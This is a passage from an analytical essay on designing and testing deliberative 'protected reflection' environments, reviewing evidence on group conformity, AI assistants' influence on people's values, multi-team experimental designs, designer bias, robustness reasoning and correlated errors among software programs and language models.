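- Polarization is the movement of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale.
- Domination is the movement of the group's average towards the initial average of its advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better paid.

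Homogenization, polarization and domination were all close to zero on average. Homogenization was 0.013, less than if one member at each end of a spread-out group of twenty had moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Polarization was −0.022, so groups became very slightly more moderate. Average domination was between −0.015 and 0.008, depending on the kind of advantage. Individuals moved by 0.20 of the scale on average, so these small effects were not due to participants keeping their original opinions.

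Luskin and colleagues take this as evidence that participants in deliberative polls mostly weigh arguments on their merits. It is good evidence against strong group pressure in these polls, but less informative about the influence of designers, because every group in a poll received the same briefing. Suppose a slanted briefing lowered everyone's score by 0.1 in groups that began at an average of 0.6. Homogenization would be zero and the shift would count as moderation, so the three measures would not show that the briefing had caused it.

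Much of the reassuring evidence comes from people invested in the method. Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, co-authored this analysis and helped run the Tanzanian and Finnish experiments. Farrar's team, which did not include him, reached a similar conclusion. J-PAL reports that neither the size of a group nor publicizing members' survey answers affected individual opinions, and that a deliberative setting can be built in which group composition has no effect. The experiments could not isolate which features of the setting were responsible.

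Luskin and colleagues suggest that several features of deliberative polls limit conformity. The polls do not ask groups to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage participants from announcing which policy they favour, and organisers recruit and seat participants at random. The researchers expect more conformity in formats that lack these features. Protected reflection is meant to produce a verdict, so its designers may have to give up at least the first safeguard, or else collect individual conclusions privately and combine them afterwards.

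The evidence on these suggestions is mixed. Baccaro and colleagues cite a Finnish experiment on nuclear energy, by Setälä and others, in which some groups voted by secret ballot and others had to write a common statement. Opinions did not change in systematically different ways between the two, although people who had to write a statement learned more. The Geneva experiment also goes against the advice to discourage early declarations, since participants were least affected by other group members' views when everyone had to declare a position first. The two findings may be compatible if an early declaration protects people from pressure at first and a later show of hands increases it, but testing this would require varying the timing within one experiment.

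### AI conversation partners

The 200 participants at the invented site would each talk to an AI assistant for months. Designers might hope to keep it neutral by telling it to help people think and never to recommend an answer. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested this kind of instruction with 200 adults in the United States. They assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and 50 to a control condition.

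Each participant gave advice on three real dilemmas from an online forum. In one, a 23-year-old who helps pay the household's rent and cares for a disabled sibling has signed a lease two hours away. After writing each piece of advice, participants rated from 1 to 6 how well short descriptions of people's values matched their own. The researchers averaged the ratings for personal values, such as independence and success, and subtracted the average for social values, such as security and care for others.

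All participants did the first and third dilemmas without AI. For the second, those in the three chatbot conditions spent up to ten minutes exchanging at least five messages with a "thinking partner". Its instructions named no values and prohibited it from settling the question. The control group instead read a fixed text that another AI had assembled from the same three models' restatements of the dilemma.

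After the conversations, participants had moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with the control group, about two-fifths to half of a standard deviation. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, the value placed on achievement and power. By the end of the third dilemma, the difference had shrunk to almost nothing. All three systems moved people in much the same direction, so comparing ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users only with one another would have missed the shift.

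The control group also read AI-written text, which makes this more informative than comparing people with and without AI. But the conversations took a median of 3.7 minutes longer, and the chatbots could add new considerations, while the fixed text contained only those already in the dilemma. Either difference could help explain the result. With 50 people per group, the experiment could also have missed moderate differences between the three systems. Rahman and colleagues did not score which action participants recommended, so the change in reported values may not have altered anyone's conclusion.

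In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to change people's minds. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four scenarios with the persuasive chatbot, and for four others they discussed non-moral matters with a different chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5 on a nine-point scale, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

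Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating in the leniency condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people with data on the strictness condition, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of the other scenarios hardly changed. Participants' views on how severely to punish the offender changed much less consistently than their views on how wrong the act was.

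The chatbot argued for lower ratings when a participant's first rating was high and for higher ratings when it was low, which complicates the result. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a lower one later even if nobody argues with them, and the reverse is true for low ratings. This tendency, regression to the mean, would move ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled it out as an explanation. The control scenarios are a weak check, however, because they mixed high and low ratings, whose shifts would largely cancel out. A cleaner experiment would assign the direction at random, so that some people who already thought an act very wrong heard arguments for judging it even more harshly. That would also be closer to the earlier proposal to give two assistants opposite instructions.

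The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how long the influence lasts. Participants in Hong Kong rated the same scenarios again and could have remembered their answers or the chatbot's arguments. The American participants faced a new dilemma and answered questions about their values in general. An assistant could therefore have a lasting effect on a particular judgement, such as whether it is wrong to discount the welfare of future people, while its effect on broader values fades.

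AI can also contribute to a discussion without pushing it in one direction. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes a bot that added missing perspectives to online conversations and widened the range of arguments, even when people knew it was an AI. A bot like this could add, for instance, a religious view of duties to the unborn that the designers' briefing had left out, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as missing. In spring 2026, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues ran an experiment with about 400 Finnish students for *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, independently varying whether AI helped participants learn and whether it helped combine their viewpoints.

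### Size and duration

These effects are difficult to rank because the researchers used different scales, and a change in votes is not directly comparable with a change in average ratings. Some differences are still large enough to matter in a close decision. The researchers usually took their last measurement within hours.

| Feature changed | Main comparison | Measured difference | Last measurement |
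|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator's stated view | Advocate or neutral (Spada and Vreeland) | About 20 percentage points towards the less popular option | Same session |
| Speaking rule | Strict turns or none (Spada and Vreeland) | 17 points in one vote, none detected in the other | Same session |
| Opening rule | Introductions or positions first (Baccaro and colleagues) | About 1.4 points on a 0–10 scale | Same evening |
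| Form of moderation | Human or automated (Herne and Grönlund) | Slight | After the event |
| AI told to persuade | Persuasive or non-moral chat (Teng and colleagues) | 0.5 to 1.3 points on a 1–9 scale at first | Two weeks, with the change still present |
| AI told to stay neutral | Conversation or fixed text (Rahman and colleagues) | 0.3 to 0.4 points, from 1–6 ratings | One task later, close to zero |

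Effects were large when a moderator or chatbot argued for a side. Designers can prohibit that, and an outsider can read the scripts and instructions to confirm that they did. The opening and speaking rules are more troublesome because they look harmless and every discussion needs some way to begin. But the evidence for each of their effects comes from a few groups discussing one question, and it doesn't show that introductions would also make people less generous to future generations. The evidence that moderating style, automation and group pressure have small effects covers more people, mostly in settings with balanced briefings and experts available.

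None of these experiments followed people for months. Participants at a long-running site might notice within weeks that a moderator is partisan, or find the missing arguments themselves, but they might also come to trust an assistant that had been useful every day. Even a temporary effect could matter, because a participant who consulted the assistant just before the final vote would vote while the effect was strongest.

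Very small lasting effects could matter too. Suppose each day's conversation permanently shifted participants' views by 0.02 points on the scale that Rahman and colleagues used, far too little for an experiment with 200 people to detect. If nothing counteracted these shifts, they would add up to 2.6 points over 130 days, about six times the largest shift the researchers measured. People's views probably do not change so regularly, but a short experiment cannot rule out a gradual buildup. Researchers would have to measure participants' views repeatedly over months, with comparable groups using differently designed assistants. They would also need to vary the design choices that these experiments did not, including the order of the reading, the stopping date and the isolation of the site.

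## What happens when people are randomly assigned to independently built environments?

Testing design choices one at a time would take too long, because ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 different environments, and the effect of one choice may depend on another. For instance, opening with introductions might matter only when the briefing gives little detail. Any team that builds a protected environment has to make all these choices, so researchers could ask several teams to build complete environments for the same question, randomly assign participants to the environments, and see how much the verdicts differ. Nobody has done this for protected reflection, but economists and psychologists have done it with short online experiments about morality, which give a first idea of how large the differences might be.

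### How a multi-environment trial works

A trial of this kind would run roughly as follows:

1. The organisers write down the question, the questionnaire that participants will answer at the end, and the minimum standards for every environment, such as telling participants no falsehoods.
2. Several teams each design an environment without seeing one another's plans, and hand in the complete design before any participant arrives.
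3. Someone outside the teams draws participants from a common pool and assigns them to environments by lot.
4. Each environment runs at least twice, with different people.
5. Everyone who was assigned to a site answers the final questionnaire, including those who left early, and the organisers publish the results from every site.

If participants chose their own environment, religious people might favour one and economists another, and the groups' conclusions would differ for that reason alone. When participants are assigned at random, any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the environments.

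Each environment has to run more than once because its participants influence each other, so 200 people who live together for six months do not form 200 independent opinions. One persuasive participant could shift a whole site, and after a single run nobody could separate that person's influence from the effect of the reading list. If a second group at the same site, without that person, ends up close to the first group and far from participants in the other teams' environments, the design is the better explanation. The analysis also has to include people who leave early, because a site whose sceptics got bored and went home would otherwise seem to have persuaded everyone.

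A simple model describes what the trial measures. It treats the verdict of one group as a sum:

y = μ + P + E + PE + ε

- μ is the overall mean across all populations and environments.
- P is the population term, the amount by which people of a certain kind end up above or below that mean wherever they go.
- E is the environment term, the amount by which a site raises or lowers the verdicts of everyone who attends it.
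- PE is the interaction, the extra effect that a particular site has on a particular kind of person.
- ε is error, which covers the luck of the draw and accidents such as the carpenter.

Suppose the average verdict overall is that people should give up 5 per cent of their income for future generations. Participants who arrive with strong concern for the future finish 2 percentage points higher on average, and Team B's site lowers verdicts by 1 point on average. Strongly concerned people resist Team B's materials a little, which adds back 0.5, and the carpenter adds 0.3. This group's verdict is therefore 5 + 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 6.8 per cent. Researchers can't recover these five numbers from the 6.8 alone, but they can estimate how much each term varies if they have several populations, several sites and at least two runs of each combination.

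The verdict depends on what participants bring with them if P varies a lot, and on who built the site if E does. The standard deviation of E is τ, the measure of design heterogeneity. The interaction also needs attention because averaging across participants can hide it. For example, a site that raised religious participants' scores by 2 points and lowered those of equally many secular participants by 2 would have an environment term of zero.

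### Forty-five designs for one moral question

The largest experiment of this form, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), tested whether competition affects moral behaviour. That question is itself relevant here, because the case for protected reflection rests partly on a fear of what competition does to people. The organisers invited research teams to design an online experiment on the question, received 95 designs and randomly selected 50. Four of those teams never delivered their software and a fifth design proved unworkable on the recruitment platform, which left 45. The organisers then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the remaining designs, about 400 to each.

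Every design had to compare competitors with non-competitors, pay participants real money, avoid deception and take no more than 15 minutes. Each team decided what counted as competition and as moral behaviour. In one design, participants solved puzzles and earned 10 pence for each one they reported solving, and competitors earned a 70-pence bonus if they reported more than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured how much people exaggerated their scores. In another, participants moved sliders on a screen and then divided 50 pence between themselves and a charity. In the competitive version, the fastest of 25 people won £10. A third team handed out symbolic medals, then let participants pay to raise or lower what others in their group received.

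Huber and colleagues put these different measures on one scale using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual behaviour. Negative values mean competitors behaved worse. The average across the designs was −0.086, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small, so competition seems to do slight harm.

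Someone who had seen only one of the designs could easily have reached a different conclusion. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, competition made behaviour worse in seven designs, made it better in two, and had no clear effect in 36. Some of this variation is chance, because a sample of 400 people gives an imprecise estimate. Cochran's Q, a standard test, checks whether the results vary more than chance would produce. It squares the distance between each design's result and the average, divides by the variance expected from sampling alone, and adds up the 45 answers. If every design had the same true effect, Q should be near 44, one less than the number of designs, but it was 161.5.

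The statistic I² turns the excess into a percentage of the variation:

I² = (Q − 44) / Q = (161.5 − 44) / 161.5 = 72.8%

Almost three-quarters of the variation in results came from real differences between the designs. Differences between participants or statistical methods could not have caused this variation, because a lottery assigned participants to the designs and the organisers analysed every design in the same way for this calculation.

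I² is of limited use for planning a trial because it depends on the number of participants. With 4,000 people per design instead of 400, chance would have contributed much less to the variation in results, and I² would have risen to about 96 per cent even though the designs' true effects differed no more than before. With 40 people per design, it would have fallen to about 20 per cent. A more useful figure is τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, which are the effects the designs would show with unlimited participants. Huber and colleagues estimated τ at 0.169, with an interval from 0.140 to 0.254, so a design's true effect typically differed from the average effect by about twice the size of that average.

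The average effect is 0.086 below zero and the standard deviation of the true effects is 0.169, so zero is about half a standard deviation above the average. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 30 per cent of new designs would have a true effect of the opposite sign to the average. Recruiting more people for one of those designs would only make its team more confident in the wrong conclusion about the direction of the average effect.

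More participants reduce sampling error but leave the effect of the design untouched. Huber and colleagues' designs had an average sampling error of 0.108, so the uncertainty of a single design, taken as an answer to the general question, is √(0.169² + 0.108²), or 0.20. With unlimited participants it would fall only to 0.169. Averaging over 45 designs divides both sources of uncertainty by √45, which brings the total to about 0.03. The same formula shows what would have happened if the organisers had divided about 18,000 people differently:

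| Number of designs | People in each | Uncertainty of the average (standard error, in units of d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 1,200 | 0.05 |
| 45 | 400 | 0.03 |

For protected reflection, this suggests that a funder who can afford 1,000 participants would learn more from five sites of 200 than from one site of 1,000. The advantage shrinks if the five teams designing the sites think alike, because their errors don't cancel out.

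Before the data came in, each team rated ten of the other designs from 0 to 10 for how informative they were. The ratings explained almost none of the spread in results, which suggests that a funder could not avoid the expense of running many designs by asking experts to pick the best one. Evidence of real differences was weaker among the better-rated half of the designs than among the rest, but halving the number of designs also weakens the test, so it is hard to say whether good designs agree more.

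Huber and colleagues also tried to identify which features of the designs were responsible. They classified the designs by the kind of moral behaviour measured, whether winning paid money, and whether behaving badly helped people win, but together these features accounted for only 6.4 per cent of the heterogeneity. One reason may be that design choices interact. Huber and colleagues describe a simulation by Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, who had asked many teams to analyse the same data on immigration. The simulated results depended entirely on 23 analytical choices, yet a model that included all 23 could explain at most 16 per cent of the variation, because it could not capture how they interacted. Someone who checked a protected environment one feature at a time could therefore approve every feature and still miss their combined effect.

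### Rerunning a design and replacing it

*Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) shows why running an environment again with new people is not enough to check it. In the experiment, fifteen teams designed short online studies for five questions, most of them about moral judgement. One question was whether people morally admire somebody who keeps working after coming into money. Another was whether people who judge by rules and duties are happier than people who judge by outcomes. The teams did not see each other's materials, and the organisers did not tell them which answer earlier unpublished research had favoured. Up to 13 teams worked on each question, and together they produced 64 sets of materials.

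For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Chance accounted for only 1 to 24 per cent of the variation, depending on the question. The differences were also larger than in the competition experiment. Huber and colleagues put the average τ at about 0.4 for the four questions measured in units of d. Their rules on payment, deception and format may have made the designs in the competition experiment more similar, though nobody has tested that explanation.

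Landy and colleagues then repeated the study with about 7,500 new people from a different survey company. Across the 64 sets of materials, the old and new results correlated at 0.92. Designs that had produced a large effect or a reversed one generally produced the same kind of effect again, so the variation was a stable property of the materials. The five original findings held up with their original materials when the researchers combined both samples, but three had no real support once the other teams' designs were included.

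The same could happen in a protected environment. If a site recommended 8 per cent each time it ran, its designers might reasonably call the result reliable, but the groups may have agreed because they all read the same books. Running the site again can rule out the carpenter as the explanation, but only a site built by a second team can rule out the reading list.

The rerun also shows the effect of the population term, or possibly of the interaction. Effects were generally smaller in the new sample. They were significantly smaller for 21 of the 64 sets of materials and significantly larger for only one. The most likely reason is that the two companies supplied somewhat different people, although Landy and colleagues could not identify which difference mattered. If they had given half the designs to one company's recruits and half to the other's, they could have mistaken a difference between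 people for a difference between designs.

No team was consistently better than the others at finding the expected effects, and teams that found large effects on one question did not tend to find them on the next. So if one group of designers got results close to the average in a trial about future generations, that would not be enough reason to let them build the only site for a question about animals.

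Outsiders could partly predict what a design would do. Landy and colleagues showed the materials to 141 scientists, whose average predictions of the effect sizes had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual ones. Much of this accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were plausible, but the scientists also had some success in predicting which designs for the same question would find larger effects. Checkers could therefore collect forecasts before a site opens and ask its designers to explain any bias toward a conclusion that the forecasters expect. But designers who can predict the effects of their materials can also choose materials that steer participants toward a particular conclusion.

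### Testing whether designers' views predict verdicts

A large τ would show that the design influences the verdict, but not that designers are steering, since the sites might differ through accidents of scheduling. To detect steering, the organisers need to know what each team wanted. Before the teams start work, the organisers could ask every designer, in confidence, what share of income people ought to give up. They could then check whether teams that favoured a higher figure built sites that produced higher verdicts:

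verdict at a site = a + b × (designers' preferred verdict) + remainder

The slope b measures steering. If it is zero, designers' preferences make no difference on average, however much the sites vary. If it is 0.3, a team that favours 10 per cent will tend to produce a verdict 3 percentage points higher than a team that favours 0 per cent. The test would also detect unintended steering. Landy and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this happens in moral psychology. Researchers who think moral judgement is intuitive tend to test it with simple, emotional stories, while those who think it rests on reasoning prefer complicated dilemmas.

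Such a test needs many teams. Suppose the designers' preferred figures have a standard deviation of 3 points, and verdicts vary between sites by 2 points for unrelated reasons. With ten sites, the standard error of b is about 2 / (3 × √10), or 0.21. An estimate of 0.3 would be compatible with anything from a slightly negative slope to a slope of 0.7. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true slope of 0.3, the organisers would need about 40 sites. They would also need designers who disagree, because if every team favours 8 per cent, comparing the teams cannot reveal that they all pushed towards it.

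The best-known attempt at a test like this concerns data analysis, and researchers still dispute the result. In the project led by Breznau, 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Beforehand, they said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues concluded that prior beliefs barely predicted the outcome and that more than 95 per cent of the variation remained unexplained.

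Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the estimates and reached a different conclusion. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programmes, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The gap between the two kinds of team equalled the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates. Five choices, including whether to measure immigration as a stock of residents or a yearly flow, together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

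Their explanation for the earlier null result is that the first analysis compared teams with different views while holding their modelling choices constant. If researchers' views affect results through those choices, this comparison removes the effect it was meant to detect. Similarly, an analyst of protected environments who compared only sites with identical reading lists would find that designers' views made no difference, even if those views had determined the reading lists.

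But the new result is fragile. The average estimates of the opposing camps differed by only 0.033 before any adjustment, and by 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience and, above all, academic discipline. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) object to the adjustment for discipline. It compares teams with the same disciplinary make-up, and four teams had a make-up that no other team shared, so they dropped out of the comparison, along with 80 estimates that went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

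Auspurg and Brüderl call the original categories a coding error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny this and say that nothing in the comment requires them to change their conclusions. They found an effect in 88 per cent of 883 versions of the analysis, using a lenient 10 per cent threshold for significance. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, an essay on the dispute, Auspurg and Brüderl found one in only 3 of 84 versions, the original and two close variants of it. The result depended on which versions the analysts thought reasonable, which is the problem both papers were written to study.

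In *The new rule in economics* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman objects that the reply to the critics awards a star for significance at 20 per cent. He would prefer the researchers just to say that their data are noisy. That seems the fairest summary, because only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, too few to show whether researchers' views affected the results. Nobody assigned those views at random either, so even a robust correlation could reflect some other difference between the teams.

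The dispute offers practical lessons for a test of steering. Before they see any verdicts, the organisers should publish their exact analysis, including which characteristics of the teams they will adjust for and why. They should recruit similar numbers of teams from both sides and ask designers about the verdict itself rather than a related attitude. A commenter on the essay points out that some libertarians favour immigration because they expect it to weaken support for welfare, so a "pro-immigration" researcher would not obviously want to find that it strengthens that support.

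Designers may also hide their views. Borjas and Breznau suspect that some researchers hid theirs, since the project's leaders could see the answers and hostility to immigration is unpopular in universities. A team that intended to steer participants would have the strongest reason to lie. The organisers could partly address this by checking what designers had written or signed before hearing of the trial.

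### From fifteen minutes to six months

The tasks in the experiments by Huber's and Landy's teams took minutes. Participants did not study, argue for weeks or sleep on a decision, so their value of τ is not an estimate for a six-month site. It could be larger or smaller there, since both the designers' influence and the participants' chances to correct for it grow with time.

Differences in measurement probably inflate τ in the competition experiment, because one team recorded cheating, another recorded gifts to charity, and competition may well affect these differently. In a multi-environment trial, everyone would answer the same final questionnaire. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, studied another project, in which many teams analysed the same data and reached widely different results. They argue that the teams mostly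 interpreted a vague question differently, and that results vary little once the question is precise.

Fixing the wording of the question makes a trial more precise, but a comparison between sites then cannot reveal the wording's influence, because all the sites share it. For example, asking "What do we owe future generations?" might raise every verdict by 2 points and leave τ at zero. The organisers could randomly assign two wordings to the sites, but they would have to do the same for anything else they standardised.

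Another difference works in the opposite direction, because verdicts could vary between designs even where treatment effects do not. The competition experiment measured a treatment effect, the gap between two groups that had gone through the same design. If a team's friendly instructions made both groups equally more generous, the gap would stay the same and the influence would not show up in τ. A verdict has no control group, so anything about a site that makes people more generous directly affects the figure they recommend.

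Long trials take far more of participants' time than short ones. The 18,123 participants in the competition experiment gave at most about 4,500 hours in total, or some 570 eight-hour days. A trial with 45 sites of 200 people each, meeting for 130 days, would take 1.17 million participant-days, and running every site twice would double that. Simulated participants would be far cheaper, but only people can show how people respond. A real trial would probably have only a few sites, too few to estimate τ well. If the true verdicts of five sites had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard deviation across all the sites that teams might have built could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.7 points.

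People are also more likely to drop out of a long trial. In the competition experiment, about 8 per cent of participants dropped out, even though it lasted no more than 15 minutes. In four of the 45 designs, competitors and non-competitors dropped out at different rates, and when Huber and colleagues took this into account, τ fell from 0.169 to 0.153. Over six months, many more people would leave, for reasons that could easily depend on the site. A site with good childcare would keep more parents, who may think differently about future generations.

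Random assignment makes the people at different sites comparable on average, so a trial can show how the sites affect a group's conclusions. Even with unlimited money, it cannot show what any one participant would have concluded elsewhere, because nobody can meet the same arguments for the first time twice. Two sites might both finish with 60 per cent of participants in favour of a large sacrifice, although many who voted for it at one site would have voted against it at the other. Comparing people who arrived with similar values would reveal some of these reversals, but not those that depend on something the first questionnaire did not cover.

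## How independent are environments built by different teams?

Participants at different sites could reach the same conclusion because the teams that built the sites made the same choices, whatever the participants valued. Suppose five teams each build a site, and participants at every site decide people should give up about 5 per cent of their income for future generations. A multi-environment trial with that result would find very little difference between designs. But the five teams may have gone to similar universities, read the same philosophers and given participants the same AI assistant.

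*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) gives an everyday example of the problem. Someone steps on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers, and they all show 300 pounds. She should believe them, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if a different fault in each scale produced the same reading. If the scales might contain the same faulty part, their agreement rules out chance but does not establish her weight.

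### The robustness argument

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what agreement between theoretical models is worth. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) describes a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on a result. Much of the debate concerns the ecologist Richard Levins's version of this idea.

Every mathematical model of a population simplifies, so we cannot tell from a single model whether its result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed building several models that make different simplifications but share a biological assumption. If they lead to similar results, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His three models all supported the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to live in a broader range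 of conditions. One allowed only a few distinct habitats, another a continuous range, and the third tracked a single gene. The claim that populations able to grow faster end up smaller on average did not hold up, because adding one term for outside predators could reverse it.

Orzack and Sober (1993) objected to this reasoning in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*. According to Weisberg's (2005) account of the objection in *Robustness Analysis*, a result that follows from every model must be true if at least one model is true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence for the result. False models can agree because they share a false assumption, just as five sites can agree because they share a bias.

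Levins (1993) argued in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* that most models are partly true. He divided each model into a core that all the models share and a part that varies. If the core gives the same result with every plausible version of the variable part, the result depends on the core. Researchers still need observations to find out whether the core is true.

In a trial of protected environments, the core is everything the sites have in common. It includes the participants, because the organisers draw them from one pool. A checker hopes that the participants explain the verdict, but the core also includes any choice that all the teams made, such as measuring what we owe the future in money. Agreement between the sites therefore cannot show how much of the verdict comes from the participants and how much from those shared choices.

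A checker can narrow this down by changing one shared choice at a time. Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* defends this approach with a result about poisons that kill both predators and prey. An early model implied that such a poison leaves more prey and fewer predators, but it assumed that prey could not hide. Ecologists later derived the same result for prey that can hide. Lehtinen argues that when a result holds without one of its assumptions, researchers should become more confident that the remaining ones matter.

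If a sixth site replaced the AI assistants with human librarians and reached the same verdict, the checker could largely rule out the assistants as the explanation. The checker would then have more reason to credit the participants, but also to suspect the reading list if all six sites used a similar one. By Lehtinen's reasoning, replacing a feature nobody suspected would add very little. Teams should therefore start by replacing the features critics distrust most.

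The debate about models is unresolved. Harris argues that models with the same core cannot be independent in the way some defenders require, because once one gives a result, a modeller expects the next to give it too. She also points out that a person's weight causes the reading on a scale, whereas the facts about a population do not cause a model's conclusion. Protected environments are more like scales, since participants' values help cause the verdict. Agreement among several environments can therefore be evidence, provided they don't share a fault.

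### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers have measured how often separate teams share faults. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs for the same task without consulting each other, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million. By 1986, engineers had already installed pairs of separately written programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling around Gothenburg. That year, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether the failures of such programs are independent.

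Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests.

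The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 per cent of cases. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if each had failed independently at its own rate. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programs from the two universities had faults in common, despite the distance between the campuses. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others. One common mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

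Knight and Leveson doubt that the specification caused the common faults, even though all 27 students had read it. Researchers had already found and corrected problems with it in an earlier experiment, and none of the common faults seemed to come from an error or ambiguity in the text. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same parts. This could also happen to designers of protected environments. Five teams might all find it hard to convey what life could be like in 2300, and all resort to the same thought experiment.

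The experiment also could not have detected certain errors in the specification. The researchers counted a program as correct if it matched the 28th program, which was meant to meet the same requirements. If those requirements had contained the wrong rule for recognising a missile, all 28 programs could have agreed and been wrong. A loaded question could likewise mislead participants at every site in a trial.

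Supporters of N-version programming disputed the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and three of his former students. These critics said that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and that the task was too small, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own study, which produced six programs in six languages, they removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of these was identical.

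Knight and Leveson reply that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They also point out that their own specification was six pages long and left out how to do the task, while the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures. In their view, this made the UCLA designs practically identical. Comparing such similar programs would be unlikely to reveal a fault they all shared.

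Knight and Leveson were defending their own work, but a later experiment supports them. A group led by NASA analysed 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

Using several programs still helped a great deal. A single program failed in 0.07 per cent of cases on average, while a majority of three failed in about 0.004 per cent. If the failures had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.0001 per cent. By analogy, a funder would still gain from hiring several teams to build environments, but should not multiply probabilities as if the teams' mistakes were independent.

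### Shared errors in language models

Teams that build environments today could also share errors through AI. They might all give participants an AI assistant, or ask a language model to draft the briefing and the moderators' scripts. Several studies suggest that using models from different companies reduces this risk less than one might expect.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced agreement a third of the time. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed more than 99 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of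 no public connection between them. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Several models are therefore worth fewer independent opinions than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the difference for nine models:

- GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI)
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic)
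- Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google)
- Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout (Meta)
- Qwen3-32B (Alibaba)
- Mistral Large 3 (Mistral)
- DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek)

The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if a mistake by one doesn't help predict a mistake by the other, and 1 if they always go wrong together. Across all pairs of models, this correlation averaged 0.391.

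The Kish formula, which comes from survey statistics, converts a correlation into an effective number:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If each judge's error has variance v, the average error of k correlated judges has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k, while the average error of n independent judges has variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula. For Kohli's panel, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, so the nine models count as about two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

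The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. Item difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only about 7 per cent of this shortfall. Human annotators were much more independent of each other than the models were, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of items.

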